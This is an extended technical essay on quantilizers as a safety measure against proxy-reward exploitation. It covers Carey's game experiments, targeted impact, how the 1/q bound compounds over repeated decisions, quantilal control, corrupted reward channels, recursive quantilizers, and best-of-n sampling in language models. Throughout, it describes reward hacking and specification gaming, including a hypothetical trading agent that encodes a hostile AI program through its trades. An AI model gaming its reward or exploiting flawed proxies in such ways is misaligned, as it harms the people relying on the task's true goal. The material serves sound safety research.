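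Quantilizing worked best in Hopper, although in theory it should have worked best in Pinball. Only Pinball has a guarantee, because it is the only one of the three tests in which the true reward is never above the proxy. Carey had expected an improvement in Hopper because the demonstrations with the most forward lean were also better ones. The result fits the view that an operator gains from quantilizing when U ranks γ's actions well, whatever happens outside γ. Carey concludes that quantilization may be useful well beyond the cases with a guarantee, either when the proxy is close to the true reward or when an optimiser working on the proxy would get stuck in a poor solution.

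A shortage of data may explain some of the disappointing results. At q = 0.01, the top fraction contains about 38 demonstrations in Hopper, 9 in Mountain Car and 4 in Pinball, where the networks had to learn the game from screen images. A network with only a few games to copy may play badly even if all of them are good, and the loss from less data can cancel the gain from better data. Proxy reward rose as q fell in Mountain Car and Hopper, but Carey found no clear trend in Pinball, so there the selection seems not to have carried over into the agent's play.

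### Why the tests don't check the bound

The k/q limit applies to an agent that samples from γ restricted to its top fraction. A network trained on that fraction only approximates this distribution, and its training does not guarantee that its density ratios stay below 1/q. Like any learned imitator, it may respond to an unfamiliar situation in a way that nobody in the data would have. Carey attributes error both to having only samples from γ and to only approximating the restricted distribution.

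Hopper shows the gap most clearly. People controlled each of the robot's three joints by pushing it forwards, pushing it backwards or leaving it alone. The trained networks predicted a probability for each option, but the robot applied the probability-weighted average. If people pushed a joint forwards half the time and backwards half the time, the robot would apply no force, which none of them did. Averaging also removes the randomness that the guarantee needs. So the theorem doesn't apply to the paper's most successful quantilizer, whose success is evidence more for training on well-chosen demonstrations than for the bound.

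The size of the win in Pinball also depends on λ. Carey treats λ as a measure of how much the designer dislikes the trick and lets it take any value from zero upwards. At zero, the true reward is the in-game score, so the maximiser's behaviour is not an error. When λ is large enough, the penalty means that any agent that avoids the bumpers will beat one that stays at them.

No published replication of these experiments seems to exist. The cleaning gridworld study has a similar setup, with a known gap between proxy and true reward built into a small simulated world so that the designers can measure a remedy's effect exactly. It tests constrained reinforcement learning, where the agent maximises its reward subject to limits on other quantities. Someone has to know which quantities to limit, so this is a different approach, and the study provides no direct evidence about quantilizers. Carey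 also mentions that Mishra and others independently arrived at the same selection rule in 2017. They scored plans using a learned model's estimate of how well each would perform, and said little about why selecting this way helped.

Specification gaming remains common in much larger systems. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) compares four pairs of open-source language models and finds that reinforcement learning for reasoning raised the rate of gaming by 32% to 170%. Common mitigations applied while the models were in use did not fully eliminate it. Three small games from 2019 are thin evidence that quantilizers would solve the problem at this scale.

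### Protecting one part of the world

An operator who worries about only some harms can relax the cap on density ratios. Taylor's targeted-impact quantilization keeps the cap only for one protected domain, such as a chess-playing agent's network traffic. MIRI hopes to get a disproportionate share of the benefits of maximising without a proportional share of the harms.

One way to make the idea precise is to group actions by their effect on the protected domain. If the harm depends only on the group, the agent needs to keep each group's total probability to at most 1/q times its total under γ. Within a group, it can always take the highest-scoring action. The proof is the same as for single actions, with groups in their place.

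In the trading example, suppose the operator protects only against a market crash, so there are two groups, the crash and everything else. With q = 0.5, the agent causes a crash 0.2% of the time, the same rate as an ordinary quantilizer. The rest of the time it takes the highest-scoring action that doesn't cause a crash, which is to talk up a small company's shares and then sell. Its average true utility is 9.18, compared with 6.08 for the ordinary quantilizer.

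The drawback is that the agent maximises outside the protected domain, so it now talks up shares 99.8% of the time, about 20 times as often as people do. The hidden cost of doing so is only 5 in the table. If it were 20, the agent's average true utility would fall to −5.79, but the ordinary quantilizer's only to 4.61.

So the operator has to know in advance where the harm will come from, and quantilizing was supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary. Taylor et al. (2016), in a survey of open problems in AI alignment, describe the same difficulty for attempts to limit an agent's side effects. They imagine an AI system that has to build a house for a homeless family. An operator could write a special penalty for tearing down nearby houses for materials, but nobody can list every such side effect beforehand. A ban on all large effects would also forbid the purpose of the task, because the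 improvement in the family's life is a large effect.

An alternative is to keep impact low everywhere and open a loophole for the one large effect that the operator wants. This looks like the safer default because people can usually describe the benefit they want better than they can describe all the harms they fear. If the operator forgets something under this scheme, the result is some lost performance, whereas leaving a harm out of the protected domain means having no protection from it. Targeted impact makes more sense when the agent has few ways to affect the world and the operator can check each of them, as with a chess program on an isolated computer.

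### Guarding only against costs a model can learn

Another way to narrow the class of harms is to guard only against learnable cost functions, as a commenter on Taylor's 2015 post suggested. The guarantee then covers only the costs that a second machine learning model, the cost model, can represent. The commenter thought the result would look much closer to existing work on apprenticeship learning, where a system learns a task from an expert's demonstrations.

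Targeted impact is a special case of this. If the cost model takes only the agent's network traffic as input, it can represent only costs that depend on that traffic, and the agent's other behaviour is unconstrained. A model that covers more of the agent's behaviour protects against more harms. The operator no longer has to name the harmful domain, but the choice of model determines which harms are covered, without anyone reviewing a list of them.

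A true cost that the model can nearly represent is still covered. Suppose some learnable cost function is within ε of the true one for every action. The agent's expected true cost is then at most

(average cost under γ + ε)/q + ε.

With q = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the approximation adds at most 0.11 to the usual limit. But the approximation has to be close for every action, including the rarest. If the model is right about every trade except the crash, which it treats as harmless, ε is 500 and the limit is useless. A model that learns from experience is most likely to be wrong about kinds of events missing from that experience.

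Making the cost model more powerful creates the opposite problem for an agent that has to generate its own actions. Taylor et al. discuss a system that learns to make screwdrivers from examples while a second system tries to tell its products from the originals. They note that the second system may be much better at spotting differences than the first is at removing them, for instance because the first can't get the exact shades of paint. If a cost function assigns a cost to any unfamiliar shade, its average under γ is zero, so the agent's expected cost must also be zero. An agent without the right paint could then be unable to make any screwdrivers, even though the different shade is harmless.

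A quantilizer that samples actions from γ and keeps the best never has this problem, because all its actions come from γ. The commenter wanted learnable costs for cases where q is too small for sampling to be practical and the agent has to search for good actions instead. Developers then need to build a cost model that detects a crash but ignores the paint, without knowing beforehand which differences matter.

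## What happens to the bound over repeated decisions

The operator of a trading agent can quantilize its trades in two ways. The agent can pick each trade from the top fraction q of possible trades, or treat a whole sequence of trades as one action and pick from the top fraction q of sequences. The 1/q bound applies to whichever unit the agent samples, so if it samples single trades, the bound on the whole sequence can be far looser.

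### Two games

Taylor's 2015 post illustrates this with two independent games. In each, the agent names a number between 0 and 1 and receives that much utility. The base distribution γ is uniform, and q is 0.125.

- If the agent quantilizes each game separately, both numbers always fall between 0.875 and 1. These pairs make up 1/64 of all possible pairs.
- If it quantilizes the two games jointly, it picks at random from the pairs that add up to at least 1.5, which make up 1/8 of all pairs.

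Suppose all the hidden cost comes from pairs in which both numbers are at least 0.875, which γ produces once in 64 tries. The agent that chooses separately produces such a pair every time, so its expected cost is 64 times the base level. The agent that chooses jointly produces one an eighth of the time, so its expected cost is 8 times the base level.

Choosing separately earns a higher average score, 1.875 compared with 1.667, because it selects more strictly. But a joint quantilizer with q = 1/64 has the same limit of 64 and averages 1.882. Its advantage over choosing separately is tiny for two games and grows with the number of decisions.

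### Many steps

The probability of a whole plan is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each given the steps before it. An agent that quantilizes every step can make each one up to 1/q times as likely as it is under the base distribution, so a plan of n steps can become up to (1/q)ⁿ times as likely.

With q = 0.5, an outcome can become up to about a million times more likely over 20 steps than it is under γ. If γ leads to some disaster once in ten million runs, the agent's risk is limited to about 10%, and by 24 steps the bound exceeds 100% and no longer limits the risk. The agent's risk can be as high as the bound allows. Suppose a disaster requires ten particular moves in a row, and people make each of them 10% of the time. Under γ, the disaster happens once in ten billion runs. If each move is also the best-scoring option at its step, an agent with q = 0.1 makes all ten every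 time.

A reply in the forum thread *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end* also points out that chaining together a hundred 99th-percentile actions isn't the same as picking a 99th-percentile policy, and that the results soon leave the range of ordinary behaviour. The reply leaves open whether moderation at each step has some other, poorly understood benefit. One clear drawback is that the agent ends up in situations people rarely reach, where a learned γ is least reliable.

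To hold the total factor to 100 over 100 steps, the operator needs a q of about 0.955 at each step, so the agent discards only the worst 4.5% of options. Quantilizing over several steps together gives a higher average score for the same total factor. The table assumes that each step's score is uniform between 0 and 1 and that a plan's score is the sum of its step scores, so an imitator averages 50.

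| What the agent quantilizes | q each time | Limit for the whole plan | Average total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each step | 0.955 | 100 | 52.3 |
| Blocks of 10 steps | 0.63 | 100 | 55.5 |
| The whole plan | 0.01 | 100 | 57.7 |

All three agents sample from 1% of the plans in γ, but not the same 1%. The step-by-step agent keeps the plans with no step in the bottom 4.5%, so it rejects an excellent plan with one poor step. The whole-plan agent keeps the plans with the highest totals.

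Researchers who train agents to avoid risk have found a similar mismatch. According to *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* (2025), applying a fixed risk measure such as CVaR at every step doesn't necessarily produce the best policy by that measure over the whole run.

### When costs add up

Taylor shows that the original factor of 1/q holds again under the extra assumption that the games are independent and the total hidden cost is the sum of a separate cost for each choice. Quantilizing multiplies the expected cost of each choice by at most 1/q, so it also multiplies the expected total by at most 1/q. For 100 independent trades like those in the earlier example, the imitator's expected hidden cost is 94.5. With q = 0.5, the agent's is at most 189.

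The bound over repeated trades also depends on the trades being independent. If early trades unsettle the market, even ordinary trades may later cost more than k on average.

The limit still grows with the number of choices, because the base cost does. If an ordinary trade causes a disaster once in a million trades, an agent with q = 0.1 causes one at most once in 100,000. Over 10,000 trades, its risk of causing one is at most 10%. An operator who will tolerate only 1% over the whole run can't ensure that by considering each trade separately.

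Adding up the average cost of each decision gives the average total, but not how often the total is very large. *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* (2026) proves that two strategies can have the same distribution of costs at every stage but different chances of exceeding a total budget. Its construction has two stages, each with a cost of 0 or 1. For example, suppose each stage costs 1 half the time and the budget is 1. The total exceeds the budget half the time if the two costs are always equal, but never exceeds it if exactly one stage costs 1 on every run.

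### Trades that spell out a program

Taylor warns that assuming costs are additive can be dangerous. In her example, an agent buys or sells one share of Google every minute, and γ gives each option a probability of 50%. Another computer writes a 0 to a file for each purchase and a 1 for each sale, then runs the file as a Python program after a million bits.

An agent could time its sales so that the file contains the source code of a hostile superintelligent AI. γ would make each of the agent's choices with a probability of 50%, so if costs were additive, the agent would be at most twice as costly as γ. But all the harm comes from the combination of choices, and γ would write that particular file with a probability of only 1 in 2^1,000,000.

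Taylor accepts that independent quantilization would not write the program. If the score for each minute counts only the profit from that minute's trade, nothing steers the sequence towards a working program. But designers often score an action by its expected long-run consequences, which would remove this protection. With two equally likely options and q = 0.5, the agent always takes the better-scoring option, as a maximiser would. If running the program would eventually raise the score, the agent could write it one bit at a time. A quantilizer that picked whole sequences with q = 0.5 could at most double the program's negligible probability.

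Taylor's intuition is that quantilizing separate decisions is usually safe. She asks whether some constraint on costs could permit this while ruling out the agent that writes the program. One candidate is the assumption that harm comes from small groups of choices. If the total cost is a sum of terms that each depend on at most m independent choices, the limit is (1/q)^m, however many choices the agent makes. For pairs of trades at q = 0.5, the limit is 4. This gives operators an option between the two extremes, but it doesn't answer Taylor's question, because the agent that writes the program also makes every pair of choices at most four times as likely as γ does, so the constraint doesn't rule it out.

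### Penalties on states

Kosoy's 2018 work on quantilal control extends the additive assumption to decisions that affect one another. She uses a Markov decision process (MDP), a standard model of repeated decisions. At each step, the agent is in one of a fixed set of states and chooses an action. The state and action determine the probability of each possible next state, and each state has a reward.

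In this version, the hidden cost is a non-negative penalty on each state, and the total cost is the average penalty over time. A reference policy, such as a person's usual behaviour, takes the place of γ. The rest works as in her single-decision game, with an adversary choosing the penalties and η, the proxy's average overestimate, setting their weight. For each state, let the visit ratio be the share of time the agent spends there divided by the share the reference policy spends there. Kosoy proves that

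guaranteed value = average reward − η × largest visit ratio.

The visit ratio compares shares of time spent over the whole run, so it doesn't multiply from step to step. If later steps count for less, they get less weight in those shares. Vanessa Kosoy calls a policy with the highest guaranteed value "quantilal".

This invented example has three states and η = 0.5, and its figures are long-run shares of time. In the last column, the agent has to hold cash for one step after every step with borrowed money.

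| State | Reward | Reference policy | Best policy, free movement | Best policy, cash after borrowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold cash | 1 | 90% | 0 | 9.1% |
| Hold shares | 5 | 9% | 90% | 81.8% |
| Trade with borrowed money | 20 | 1% | 10% | 9.1% |
| *Largest visit ratio* | | 1 | 10 | 9.09 |
| *Guaranteed value* | | 1.05 | 1.50 | 1.45 |

When the agent can move freely, the best policy is equivalent to an ordinary quantilizer over states with q = 0.1. When it has to return to cash, it can't restrict itself to the top-scoring states. Kosoy notes that quantilal policies in general have no simple description as sampling from a top fraction, because the agent can't divide its time among the states in every possible way.

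The best policy may still have to choose some moves at random, whereas an ordinary MDP always has an optimal policy without randomness. In the last case, a policy that always makes the same move from the same state guarantees at most 0.44, which is worse than the reference policy.

In other respects, quantilal policies are about as convenient as optimal ones. If rewards lose value at a constant rate over time, some quantilal policy is stationary, meaning that its choice depends only on the current state and not on the agent's history or the time. Kosoy also gives an algorithm that computes the guaranteed value in polynomial time, and she later added that an exact quantilal policy can be found in polynomial time too. Restraining the agent in this way is therefore not fundamentally harder than optimising without restraint. However, the best policy may depend on where the agent starts, because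 the starting state affects how often the reference policy visits each state.

The penalty assumption mainly excludes harm that depends on the order or combination of states. If the states in Taylor's example are just "bought" and "sold", no penalty on them can single out the harmful program. If the operator included the whole file in the state, the program would have its own state, which the reference policy almost never reaches, and the guarantee would cover it. But there would be about 2^1,000,000 states, so an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the number of states would be useless. *Chance-constrained selection* describes a milder form of this remedy in risk-sensitive control, where designers add the accumulated cost to the state.

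A coarse description can also hide harm within a state. If "hold shares" covers both a small holding and one large enough to move the market, the agent can switch to the large holding without changing any visit ratio. The operator must also know the transition probabilities, and the agent must observe its state accurately. Kosoy left unknown and partly hidden environments for later work.

### Choosing one state and staying there

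*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) reduces a long run of decisions to a single random choice. It studies agents that see a corrupt reward in some states. For example, standing in the shower might short-circuit a house robot's sensor and give it the maximum reward. The agent doesn't know which states are corrupt, but the designers know an upper limit on how many there are.

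Their basic quantilizing agent works as follows.

1. Wander at random until it has visited every state.
2. List the states with an observed reward of at least some threshold δ.
3. Pick one of them at random, each with the same probability.
4. Go there and stay.

This is quantilization with a uniform γ over states and a score cutoff instead of a fixed q. The analysis assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that the agent can reach any state and remain there, and that good states are common, meaning that for every δ, at most a fraction δ of the states has a true reward below δ. At least half of the states therefore have a true reward of 0.5 or more.

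Let f be the fraction of states that are corrupt. At least a fraction 1 − δ of the states passes the threshold, so the agent picks a corrupt one with a probability of at most f/(1 − δ). Otherwise its true reward is at least δ. Its average true reward is therefore at least δ × (1 − f/(1 − δ)), which is highest when δ = 1 − √f. The agent's regret is its shortfall per step compared with an agent that knows the true rewards, and it is at most

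1 − (1 − √f)².

If 0.1% of states are corrupt, δ is about 0.968 and the regret is at most about 0.06. Under the same assumptions, an agent that maximises observed reward can have a regret close to 1, the maximum. An agent that treats observed rewards only as evidence about the true ones can do just as badly, because it may settle on a corrupt state and have no way to discover that the state is corrupt.

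Most tasks don't let an agent collect reward by staying in one place. The agent could instead sample from high-reward policies, but Everitt and colleagues explain that this typically wouldn't give good guarantees. If there are many ways to reach and leave one corrupt state, most of the high-scoring policies may get their reward from it, and the agent would only be choosing among routes to that state.

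Their general version therefore builds non-overlapping sets of states, each of which supports one policy. Every state in a set must contribute at least δ divided by the number of states in that set to the policy's reward. The agent picks a state at random from these sets and follows the policy that its set supports. If m states are corrupt and the sets contain N states in total, the regret is at most 1 − δ(1 − m/N). This guarantee is weak when the agent has to travel between rewarding states. For example, if it can collect reward on only one step in ten, δ can be at most 0.1, so the bound is at least 0.9. Everitt and colleagues call this version unsuitable for practical use because of the data, memory and computation it needs.

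The test of the basic agent used a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. One, two or four goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9, and the remaining tiles had 0.1. The table gives the average true reward after a million steps, over 100 runs. Q-learning is a standard reinforcement learning method, and the softmax version adds randomness to each move, favouring moves with higher estimated value.

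| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Softmax Q-learning | Quantilizer, δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.035 | 0.378 | 0.133 | 0.049 |
| 2 | 0.031 | 0.074 | 0.594 | 0.621 | 0.504 |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.111 | 0.738 | 0.666 | 0.765 |

The quantilizers beat Q-learning in every case and softmax by a wide margin in most. With one goal tile, an even choice between the goal and the corrupt tile would average 0.45, so the results for δ = 0.5 and 0.8 are surprisingly low. High rewards were much rarer in the grid than the theorem requires, so the experiment illustrates the mechanism but doesn't test the regret limit.

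Softmax did poorly because it randomises each move rather than the choice of destination. Everitt and colleagues give an example where one action leads to a good state and all the others lead to a corrupt one. Random moves mostly end in the corrupt state, while an agent that first picks a destination at random chooses each state half the time.

With a single choice, luck also doesn't average out. With two goal tiles, the standard deviation between runs was above 0.4, because an agent that picked the corrupt tile tended to stay there. If it picked a new tile every day, its average time on the corrupt tile would be the same, but it would almost certainly visit that tile within ten days. Repeated draws are acceptable if the harm is proportional to time spent on the corrupt tile, but a single draw is much safer if one visit does irreversible harm.

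### When each round sets up the next

Errors can also accumulate if an agent's choices determine how it will quantilize later. Demski's *Recursive Quantilizers II* describes a scheme of this kind for selecting question-answering systems. People supply the first γ over systems and the first score. After each round, the process independently draws two of the selected systems, one to provide the next score and the other to provide the next γ. Because the draws are independent, no system evaluates itself. The rounds continue until another one would make no difference.

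The aim is for later systems to interpret human feedback more intelligently than the first score could, but Demski objects that the risk accumulates. If γ produces a catastrophic system with probability p, each round has a risk of up to p/q, and the process may run for many rounds.

Even adding p/q once per round assumes that every new γ is as safe as the first. If each round's output distribution became the next γ and the score stayed the same, two rounds at q = 0.1 would select the top tenth of the top tenth. After n rounds the bound would be p/qⁿ, which reaches 100% after six rounds if p is one in a million.

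Demski suggests that the total risk might stay negligible if each round is very likely to improve both the score and γ. Later systems would then be better at detecting catastrophes, and could avoid dangers that earlier rounds could only hedge against by limiting how hard they optimised. Whether the total stays negligible depends on how quickly the risk per round shrinks.

| Risk in later rounds | Limit after 10 rounds | After 100 rounds | After 1,000 rounds |
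|---|---|---|---|
| Halves each round | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 1% divided by the round number | 2.9% | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Stays at 1% | 10% | 100% | No limit |

If the risk halves with each decision, the total (1% + 0.5% + 0.25% + …) never exceeds 2%. But if it falls as 1%, 0.5%, 0.33%, 0.25% and so on, the total grows slowly without limit. A steadily falling risk is therefore not enough to keep the total bounded in a process with no fixed stopping point.

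A commenter on the post suggests requiring each round to halve the chance of a catastrophe. With q fixed, p would have to fall to about a millionth of its starting value after 20 rounds. People couldn't confirm this by reviewing samples, because the number of samples needed would double every round. The commenter instead relies on earlier systems to estimate the risk, and acknowledges that one bad estimate could lead to a catastrophe. The commenter also suggests stopping whenever the process can't safely produce a system better than all its predecessors, which would at least limit the number of rounds.

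Demski saw nothing in the process itself that would correct a bad round. If either the score or γ is bad enough in one round, the output will be bad, and that output shapes every later round. He also worried that good systems may be rarer than catastrophic ones, and together these concerns led him to suspect that quantilizers were the wrong starting point. He didn't prove that the risks can't shrink fast enough, but nobody in the discussion gave an argument that they would.

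### What counts as one decision

Before setting q, an operator has to decide which choices to treat as one decision. Choices should be grouped if together they could do harm that none of them would do alone. For a trading agent, one decision could be all the orders that affect the same market in a day. This would include orders from other copies of the agent, because a hundred copies making one trade each can move a price just as one agent making a hundred trades can.

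The operator can then have the agent sample complete plans from γ and quantilize those. A plan can be a fixed list of actions or a policy that reacts to events. Before starting, the agent has to predict how well each complete plan would score, which gets harder as plans get longer. Shorter blocks make this prediction easier, but the operator has to multiply the blocks' factors together unless there is good reason to think that their costs are additive.

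The operator can sometimes make that assumption more plausible by changing the surroundings. If the file in Taylor's example were deleted every hour, it would never hold more than 60 bits, too few for the program she describes. Separate accounts, limits on total holdings and pauses that let a market recover may do the same for ordinary trading. These changes only help with connections that the operator has noticed.

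The evidence for k must also match the unit of decision. If the unit is a sequence of 100 trades, the 3,000 clean samples needed for a 1% risk at q = 0.1 must be 3,000 complete sequences, or 300,000 trades. Reviewers have to judge each sequence as a whole, because trades that each look harmless provide little evidence about their combined effect.

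## Quantilizing by sampling from a language model

A language model can give a practically unlimited number of different responses to a prompt. Nobody can list them all with their probabilities, so an operator can't work out the top fraction q of γ as in the trading example. But the operator can draw as many responses as their budget allows, and even a small number of draws is enough to keep the 1/q guarantee.

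### Keeping the top m of N

In the following method, γ is the language model's distribution over complete responses to the prompt.

1. Draw N responses from the model independently.
2. Score each one with U.
3. Keep the m responses with the highest scores, breaking ties in any way.
4. Return one of those m at random, each with the same probability.

No response becomes more than N/m times as likely as it was under γ. The method returns a response a only if one of the N draws produces it and step 4 then picks that draw. Each draw produces a with probability γ(a). Step 4 picks a given draw with probability 1/m if it is among the top m and never otherwise, so the probability is at most 1/m whatever the other draws are. Adding up over the N draws gives

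P(a) ≤ N × γ(a) × 1/m = (N/m) × γ(a).

The limit k/q on expected harm then follows as before, with q = m/N. The proof doesn't depend on the quality of the score or the size of N, so for a given q the guarantee is the same with ten draws as with a million.

A small N lowers the average score instead, because the best tenth of a small sample may not belong to the best tenth of γ. For scores spread uniformly between 0 and 1, as in the table, this average is 1 − (m + 1)/(2(N + 1)).

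| Drawn (N) | Kept (m) | Limit on density ratio | Average score | Chance of returning a response from outside γ's top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 0.909 | 35% |
| 20 | 2 | 10 | 0.929 | 26% |
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 0.946 | 12% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 0.950 | 4% |

The operator has to measure k on the distribution that the model actually samples from. Raising the model's temperature setting makes unlikely words more common, which changes γ and may change k. Later selection also raises the limit, to 5N/m if a user runs the whole method five times and keeps their favourite result. The method must choose between complete responses, because the factors multiply if it selects token by token.

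### The cost of a small q

Each decision takes at least 1/q draws, and several times as many to approach the average score of an exact quantilizer. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* objects that this is a lot of computation for the advantage it brings, so quantilizing may not be competitive even if it is safer.

An operator who uses the same prompt many times can save some of this work. They draw N responses once and record the mth highest score, then for each decision draw responses one at a time until one reaches that score. If the first batch was unusually good, the threshold is too high, and the error affects every later decision. Averaged over possible first batches, the limit on the density ratio is N/(m − 1), so there is no finite limit when m = 1. For the top 10 of 100, the limit is 11.1, which is also the average number of draws per decision.

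At q = one in a million, even the version that uses the least compute needs a million responses per decision. A designer would then want the agent to search for a high-scoring response, for example by repeatedly editing a promising draft or by training on the score. The proof does not cover such a search, because it assumes that each candidate is drawn independently from γ. A search uses earlier scores to choose its next candidate, so it may reach a response that γ would almost never produce. Checking the cap afterwards is also difficult, because the operator can use the language model to compute γ's probability for a given text but would also need to know how likely the search was to arrive at that text.

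### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling, a popular way of improving a language model's responses, is the method above with m = 1. The developer draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. The score usually comes from a reward model, a second model that predicts which responses people would prefer.

With no ties, a response has a density ratio of

n × F^(n−1),

where F is the fraction of γ that scores lower. There are n draws that could produce the response, and the other n − 1 must all score lower. The ratio never exceeds n, so best-of-n obeys the same limit on harm as a quantilizer with q = 1/n.

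Best-of-n sampling achieves a lower average score than a quantilizer with the same limit on expected harm. With n = 10, it makes a response at the 99th percentile 9.1 times as likely as the base model does, but one at the 90th percentile only 3.9 times as likely. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 makes every response in the top tenth 10 times as likely. If scores are uniform between 0 and 1, best-of-10 therefore averages 0.909 and the quantilizer 0.95. A quantilizer with q of about 0.18 would match best-of-10's average while limiting expected harm to 5.5 times the base level instead of 10.

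The trading example gives a similar result. Best-of-10 has an average true utility of 4.51, compared with 4.90 for the 0.1-quantilizer. Its average hidden cost is lower (7.74 compared with 8.45), but so is its average proxy utility (12.24 compared with 13.35). If scores are uniform and k is 0.02, best-of-n guarantees a value of at most 0.74, at n = 6, while the best quantilizer guarantees 0.80.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that best-of-n can only return something the base model produced, so its chance of finding a rare exploit depends on the exploit's probability under that model and on the number of draws. An exploit that the model produces once in a million responses appears in 0.01% of batches of 100 and about 6% of batches of 60,000.

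### What happens to quality as n grows

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) gave early evidence in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that best-of-n can select too hard. They used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as a "gold" standard in place of human judges, and trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preference labels. They then used each proxy to select the highest-scoring of n responses from a 1.2-billion-parameter language model. As n grew, the gold score rose and then fell. Larger proxies and more training data gave better gold scores and a weaker decline.

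They summarised the best-of-n results in a formula,

gold score = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the base model, and α and β depend on the proxy. They fitted it to results for n up to 1,000 and then confirmed it at n up to 60,000. The formula implies a slow decline, because the KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. The gold score falls back to its starting level at four times the KL divergence of its peak. If the peak is at n = 100, that point is at about five million draws.

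Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove an upper bound on how far best-of-n can fall short of a good alternative policy. One part of the bound shrinks as n grows, because a larger batch is more likely to contain a good response. The other part grows as √n × ε, where ε is the reward model's root-mean-square error over γ. This part follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which the average error after selection is at most ε times the square root of the average density ratio of the returned responses, and from the same cap on density ratios, which keeps them at or below n. If ε is 0.05, this part is 0.5 at n = 100. At n = 8,192 it is 4.5, which makes the bound useless for scores between 0 and 1, since they can differ by at most 1.

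They tested n = 8,192 with the small language model Phi-3-Mini on tasks that included two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K (primary-school level) and the harder MATH. The table gives the percentage improvement in accuracy over the base model. "Pessimism" is their own method for softening the selection, explained below.

| Reward model | GSM8K, best-of-n | GSM8K, pessimism | MATH, best-of-n | MATH, pessimism |
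|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | −5.61 | 0.87 | 3.32 | 3.41 |
| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | 4.10 | 5.61 | 15.36 | 18.36 |
| Llama-RM (3 billion) | 12.12 | 12.03 | 41.74 | 41.47 |
| Armo-RM (7 billion) | 13.12 | 12.44 | 21.72 | 26.72 |

On GSM8K, selecting from thousands of responses with the weakest reward model was worse than taking a single response. With the two largest reward models, selecting from thousands was clearly better on both tasks. Many of the differences between best-of-n and pessimism are within the margin of error. The comparison also favours pessimism, because the researchers chose its best setting but fixed n for best-of-n.

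*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) explains why some reward models fail and others don't. As n grows, best-of-n draws more of its responses from the very top of the ranking, and at n = 64 nearly half come from the top 1% of γ. Quality can therefore decline only if responses at the top of the ranking are worse than those slightly lower down. A reward model can rank most pairs of responses correctly and still have this fault. In one simulation, the score ranked 83% of pairs correctly, yet quality fell as n grew.

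Their theory also says what happens at very large n when true quality has an upper and lower limit and the reward model's errors are independent of it:

- With normally distributed errors, quality keeps improving towards the best possible.
- With somewhat longer tails (a Laplace distribution), it levels off below the best.
- With heavy tails, it returns to the average under γ, because an extreme score then says almost nothing about quality.

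If the errors are larger for bad responses than for good ones, quality can fall below γ's average even when the errors are normally distributed.

The researchers examined 65 combinations of reward model and task, using public data with up to 32 responses per prompt. In six combinations, all involving writing code, the top-scoring eighth of responses was less accurate than average. With the reward model Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy peaked at n = 2 and was 5.9 percentage points lower by n = 32. Three other reward models, one of them with 340 billion parameters, lowered accuracy as soon as n was above 1, with losses of between 7.6 and 17.1 points. Over-optimisation at moderate n therefore seems severe in a few combinations and absent in most.

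### Softer selection

Picking at random from several top responses should help when the very highest scores are unreliable. *Learning Goal-Conditioned Representations for Language Reward Models* (2024) provides a test of this, although it wasn't about quantilizers. The researchers ranked 50 responses to each problem with two reward models, one better at ranking than the other, and reported what share of the top 1, 5, 10 and 25 were correct. This share is also the accuracy of a finite-sample quantilizer with N = 50.

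| Kept (m) | Limit on density ratio | GSM8K, weaker scorer | MATH, weaker scorer | GSM8K, better scorer | MATH, better scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 80.8% | 43.8% | 84.6% | 51.7% |
| 5 | 10 | 81.9% | 45.8% | 84.5% | 51.1% |
| 10 | 5 | 82.1% | 46.9% | 83.8% | 50.3% |
| 25 | 2 | 81.1% | 46.1% | 81.8% | 47.0% |

With the weaker scorer, picking at random from the top 10 responses was more accurate than taking the top one, by 1.3 points on GSM8K and 3.1 on MATH. With the better scorer, taking the top response was most accurate, but picking at random from the top five lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points on GSM8K and 0.6 on MATH, and it cut the limit on expected harm from 50 times the base level to 10 times. An operator who has already generated 50 responses can therefore get much more protection with very little loss of accuracy.

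Another approach, soft best-of-n, can return any of the n responses but favours those with higher scores. It picks each response with probability proportional to e^(λ × score). At λ = 0 the choice is uniform, and as λ grows it approaches best-of-n.

If scores lie between 0 and 1, soft best-of-n also has a limit on its density ratio that doesn't depend on n. The weights run from 1 to e^λ, so a given draw is selected with probability at most e^λ/(e^λ + n − 1). Multiplying by the n draws gives a density ratio of at most e^λ. An operator can therefore increase n and this limit will still hold, as long as λ stays fixed. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) proves a related result, that under its own version of softmax selection the average amount by which the score overstates quality approaches a finite limit as n grows.

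The softness still reduces performance. With uniform scores, a very large n and λ of about 10, the highest density ratio is 10, as for best-of-10 and the 0.1-quantilizer, but the average score is lower, at 0.900. The weights also depend on the size of the scores rather than their ranks, so if scores have no upper limit, a glitch with an enormous score is chosen whenever it is among the samples.

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, tested soft best-of-n in two ways. They first built a deliberately faulty proxy reward, using 60,000 responses that Pythia-1.4B, a small language model, generated for one prompt. The proxy matched the true reward except in a top slice, where higher proxy scores meant lower true rewards. When this slice was the top 5%, soft best-of-n with the best λ achieved about 10% more true reward than best-of-n when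 n was about 50 or more.

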